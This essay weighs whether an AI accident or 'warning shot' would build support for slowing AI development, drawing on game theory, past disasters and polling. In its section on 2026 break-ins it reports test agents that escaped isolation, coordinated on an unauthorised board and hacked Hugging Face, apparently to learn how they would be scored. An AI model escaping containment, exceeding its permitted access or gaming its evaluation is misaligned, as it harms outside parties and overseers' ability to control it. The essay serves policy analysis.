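The simplest argument is that support for slowing AI is too weak now and will come after a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AI race, cites alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AGI, would lead rivals to cooperate. The online essay *Warning shots* describes the same hope that politicians would see the danger and pass safety laws in time, though its writer has come to doubt it. Even if the forecast is right, it only gives campaigners a reason to expect little now and prepare for later, not a reason to reject a slowdown that people could get today.

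In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He adds that if governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing those who made the calls.

How much this matters depends on how much an early pause would reduce the chance of a later one. Suppose AGI would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. At the invented rates from the earlier examples, a one-year pause now would cut that risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, while a one-year pause just after AGI arrives would cut it by two-thirds, to about 7 percent. If governments could pause only once, they should wait. But suppose they have a 60 percent chance of agreeing on the later pause if they don't pause now. Pausing now as well would still reduce the average risk, unless it lowered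 the chance of the later pause below 50 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause is a small test of the worry that people will ignore later warnings if earlier ones seem unfounded. Laboratories kept training models and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were asking for slower development. The letter may have reduced its signatories' credibility somewhat, but it didn't prevent a much larger debate three years later. It doesn't show how people would react to a real pause that seemed pointless, because the pause never happened.

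Some people also object to slowing down because they think small accidents teach caution, and a slowdown would mean fewer of them. Bostrom comes close to this argument when he says a world that paused would lose the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. OpenAI's case for releasing models early rests on a similar idea.

But slower progress doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Suppose AI systems cause one serious accident every six months, and a truly dangerous system is 31 months away. About five accidents would come first. If a limit on computing power delayed the dangerous system to 46 months, as in the earlier example, seven or eight accidents would come first, and people would have more time to respond to them. Slowing down would take away the lessons from these accidents only if people also stopped using and testing the models they already had.

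Someone can predict accidents without wishing for them, just as a seismologist can forecast an earthquake and use the forecast to get buildings strengthened. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a campaigner for AI safety complains of often hearing from allies that "we just have to hope for warning shots", and calls such hopes awful. The argument that slowing down would prevent useful accidents is harder to separate from such hopes, because it implies that people's safety in the meantime is a drawback of slowing down.

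### What would have to go right

Accidents can lead to a slowdown in time only if a recoverable one comes before a fatal one. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early writers on AI safety, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, tended to think that evidence of the danger would come too late. The essay argues that this is less convincing now that AI's abilities are uneven and its takeoff may be slow. A system that is brilliant at hacking but bad at planning can get caught. But a system that plans well might wait until nobody could stop it, so a run of clumsy failures doesn't guarantee a warning from the most dangerous system.

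For an accident to build the will to slow down, people must blame the right cause. If terrorists used AI to make a virus, governments might hunt terrorists and tighten control of laboratories but leave AI development alone. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, its developer might blame a wrong setting. Both explanations could be true without accounting for the danger that a more capable system would pose.

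The response must also be fast enough. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989, and Congress passed a law on oil spills 17 months later. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, AI developers would have about 46 times as much after the same delay.

Finally, the accident has to lead to restraint instead of a faster race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear alone may not produce restraint. In a simplified version of its argument, winning the race is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent whoever wins. If a disaster is worth −100 to each side, the expected value of winning is −1 and that of losing is −10. If an accident persuades everyone that a disaster would be worth −1,000, the expected values become −91 and −100. The difference is still 9, so each side has as much reason to race as before.

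If each side thinks it is more careful than its rival, fear of disaster makes the race worse. Suppose a country puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if it wins and 15 percent if its rival does. If the harm from a disaster rises from 100 to 1,000, the benefit of winning rises from 14 to 59.

The calculation assumes that somebody will build the system anyway. In Grace's game, a rival might hold back too, and counting extinction as a greater loss sharply lowers the risk at which building alone is worthwhile. A warning shot is therefore more useful if countries can already check on each other and make a deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in outside liability, which would change what each developer stands to gain from racing.

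These conditions are hard to meet together. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 percent. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses a similar list to assess possible accidents, including pandemics caused by AI, military accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so policymakers shouldn't wait for one.

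### How past disasters changed policy

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change the law and others don't. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Focusing events push a problem up the political agenda and give groups that want change a chance to press for it, but they don't determine what governments do.

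John Kingdon argues in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, someone has already worked out a policy, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. He calls such a moment a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after a disaster may be too late.

The American drug law of 1962 fits this account well. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly over high prices, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had greatly weakened his bill. On 15 July, the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The public outcry revived the bill, and President Kennedy signed a stronger version 87 days after the article.

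Most of the harm had happened abroad, so Congress acted after what was, for the United States, a near miss. But the law's best-known rule, that companies must prove a new drug works, had little to do with thalidomide. The drug worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had held it back under an older safety law. The new law did tighten control of drug trials, through which thalidomide had reached some American patients. The disaster gave Kefauver's allies the votes they needed, but much of the law came from a debate that had begun before the disaster.

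The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 caused no known deaths, but it frightened the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and brought in new safety rules, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident sped up that decline, though people often say it ended the building of nuclear power stations in the US.

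The commission could act quickly because it already had the power to refuse a licence. If a similar accident happened in AI, no federal agency would have the same power over training.

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans but led to far less preparation for the next pandemic than that toll would suggest. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, and Congress provided only a small part. People disagreed about whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory, and the two explanations called for different precautions. In the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one participant uses Covid to question whether even a ten-year pause would lead governments to prepare. Another expects that a warning shot would mostly replace one false source of confidence with another.

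These three cases suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster leads to action, though three selected cases can't show how often disasters lead to good laws. Thalidomide and Three Mile Island did little direct harm in the US but led to quick action, because Congress already had a bill and the nuclear commission already had the power to act. Covid did enormous harm, but it left people divided over its cause and how much government control they would accept.

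### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents should have been isolated from the outside world, but from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

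At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that had happened during badly configured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth in September. Meta and Google reported incidents too, and OpenAI said in September that its agents had also probed US government websites.

The attack on Hugging Face is probably the closest thing so far to a warning shot. Hundreds of AI agents worked together, without permission, against a real company, and their developer didn't immediately know. The attack did limited damage and killed nobody.

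It is less clear what the attack was a warning about. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Someone who isn't worried about AI can say that the agents did what OpenAI had asked them to do, but in the wrong place, and that OpenAI should have contained them better. Someone who is worried can reply that a system that ignores its limits to score well on a test might also ignore them to achieve something else. Both readings are reasonable, but better security would be enough only if the first is right.

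### The response in Washington and the states

AI company employees sent the government their "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, the month of the attack. They wanted a way to slow AI if needed, not an immediate slowdown, and they wanted the government to start thinking about it without waiting for a disaster. Kingdon's work suggests this is sensible, because a government that already has a worked-out plan can use a policy window before it closes.

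Some of what governments did in the following months had begun before the attack.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Under way before the attack? | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January | Yes | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | None yet |
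| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | No | None, still in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Late July, from a June draft | Partly | None, a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September | No | No new limits |
| White House accord | 29 September | Apparently not | None, voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed on 30 September | Yes, according to Axios | No new limits |

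The states were already fighting the White House over AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration called a Utah AI safety bill "unfixable" in February, and that the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws for three years. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has chosen narrower rules on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

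In Congress, the clearest reaction to the attack was the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would require companies with the largest AI systems to be able to shut them down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or stop a system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

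Yet the bill as introduced probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, and the attack began inside a test. Like Kefauver's rule on whether drugs work, the bill could still be useful, but it wouldn't fix the problem that drew attention to it.

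The FRONTIER Act is broader. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, dates the bill to June. But the bill has a higher number than the Kill Switch Act, and the House numbers bills in the order they are introduced, so June is probably the date of an earlier draft. The attack may have helped the bill, but work on it had already begun.

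By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency could oversee it.

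Other bills, which seem more modest than a ban, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers or operators. This is close to the kind of liability that could change the incentives described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a selfish reason to be careful even if its rivals aren't.

The White House's accord of 29 September relies on companies' voluntary promises of internal controls and outside audits. Reuters points out in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* that the accord states no consequences for a company that breaks them. When Reuters asked about Trump's handling of AI, an official cited a new task force and said its job was to ensure that "America continues to lead the world", a goal closer to racing than to slowing down.

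The White House had acted more firmly a few months earlier, when Claude Mythos's hacking ability led it to introduce something close to mandatory approval for frontier models. Evidence of what a model can do may therefore prompt a government to act even if no accident has happened, especially if officials can see the threat to their own networks.

### What voters already believed

People who expect support for slowing AI to come after a warning shot assume that the public doesn't support it before one. American polls provide little evidence for that assumption. In October 2026, 62 percent of voters told Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. About the same share had said so in August 2025, nearly a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

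Concern about AI and opposition to local data centres were also common before July. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a March Pew report in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a spring Gallup poll in which 71 percent opposed data centres in their area.

The incidents may have hardened opinion a little. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the rise could be chance. Even if it is real, it came after a month in which AI companies had called for a slowdown, and 69 percent of respondents had followed that news. Nobody can separate the effect of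 the accidents from that of hearing the heads of AI companies say they were worried.

Support for slowing down was broad by then. In the same poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a larger poll from late September in which 64 percent of adults, and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most also favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026).

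People who fear different harms from AI may want different policies. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction. The high concern about hacking fits the summer's news. But someone who worries mainly about hacking may want stronger cyber defences, which might require more capable AI, and someone who worries about jobs may want retraining.

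Politicians also face little pressure to choose one side's approach. In the poll that Labow reports, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, less than a quarter trusted the Democrats, and less than a quarter trusted the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

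*Warning shots* questions whether an accident can unite people who no longer get the same information. There was some sign of this problem in 2026. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. From the left, an opinion piece in Common Dreams described the attention to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of AI as a "PR frenzy". But disagreement over motives hadn't stopped majorities in both parties from wanting the government to keep AI under human control.

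### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll can't show how much the accidents mattered, because the question also covered data centres, which many people opposed for other reasons.

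Data centres were unpopular in the 2026 midterms. Democrats who took a hard line against them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed to restrict them. These measures could slow AI by limiting its computing power, but voters were probably moved more by anger over electricity bills, noise and local land than by fear of losing control of AI. People who want a slowdown may get part of one without an accident, though a company can avoid a local ban by building somewhere else.

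When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Trump, who opposes limits, will still be president. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. Lieu wants the outgoing Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking that bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

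By early December, the incidents had not led to any binding federal limit on AI development. They had led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work, and had given both political parties a concrete example to argue about. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The drug law of 1962 took less time than that, but the oil-spill law took more than three times as long, so it is too early to say that Congress won't act. Congress was still slow compared with the technology, since companies released several new frontier models while it debated.

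Congress may act sooner on chips. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the yearly defence bill. Kingdon would expect these proposals to have an advantage, because members had already drafted them and both parties could accept them. They would slow China, not the American companies whose agents had broken into other organisations.

### Larger accidents and repeated ones

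People who still expect a warning shot to work can reply that the break-ins were too small. Nobody died, most Americans lost nothing, and few people had heard of Hugging Face. If an AI system shut down a power grid for a week, millions of people would know what they had lost. Three Mile Island changed policy without killing anyone, but it did make about 140,000 people leave their homes.

A larger accident would probably do more to build the will to slow down. But the larger the accident needed, the greater the chance that humanity could not recover from it. Suppose only very serious accidents can move Congress to act, and one in four accidents of that size would be fatal to humanity. Waiting for the first one would then mean a 25 percent chance of extinction before any new law passed. An AI system able to cause that much damage by itself might also be able to resist attempts to stop it.

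Repeated small accidents could instead make people less careful. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA engineers first found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1981. The shuttle kept returning safely, so managers and engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, a seal failed and the Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

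AI companies could make the same mistake. If agents escape from ten tests and do little harm each time, the eleventh escape may look like a routine security problem, even if the agents are much more capable by then. The polls don't show that the public has become used to such incidents, but they cover only a few months. Employees who see these incidents every week are probably the most likely to get used to them, and outsiders can't easily poll them about incidents their companies keep secret.

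People are more likely to learn from small accidents if someone outside the company has to find out what went wrong. Outside investigators have made flying much safer by treating near misses as evidence of what could cause the next crash. California's reporting rule is a start. In November, members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine the causes of serious AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. It already has more than two dozen members, but it can't compel a company to hand over its records or stop a training run.
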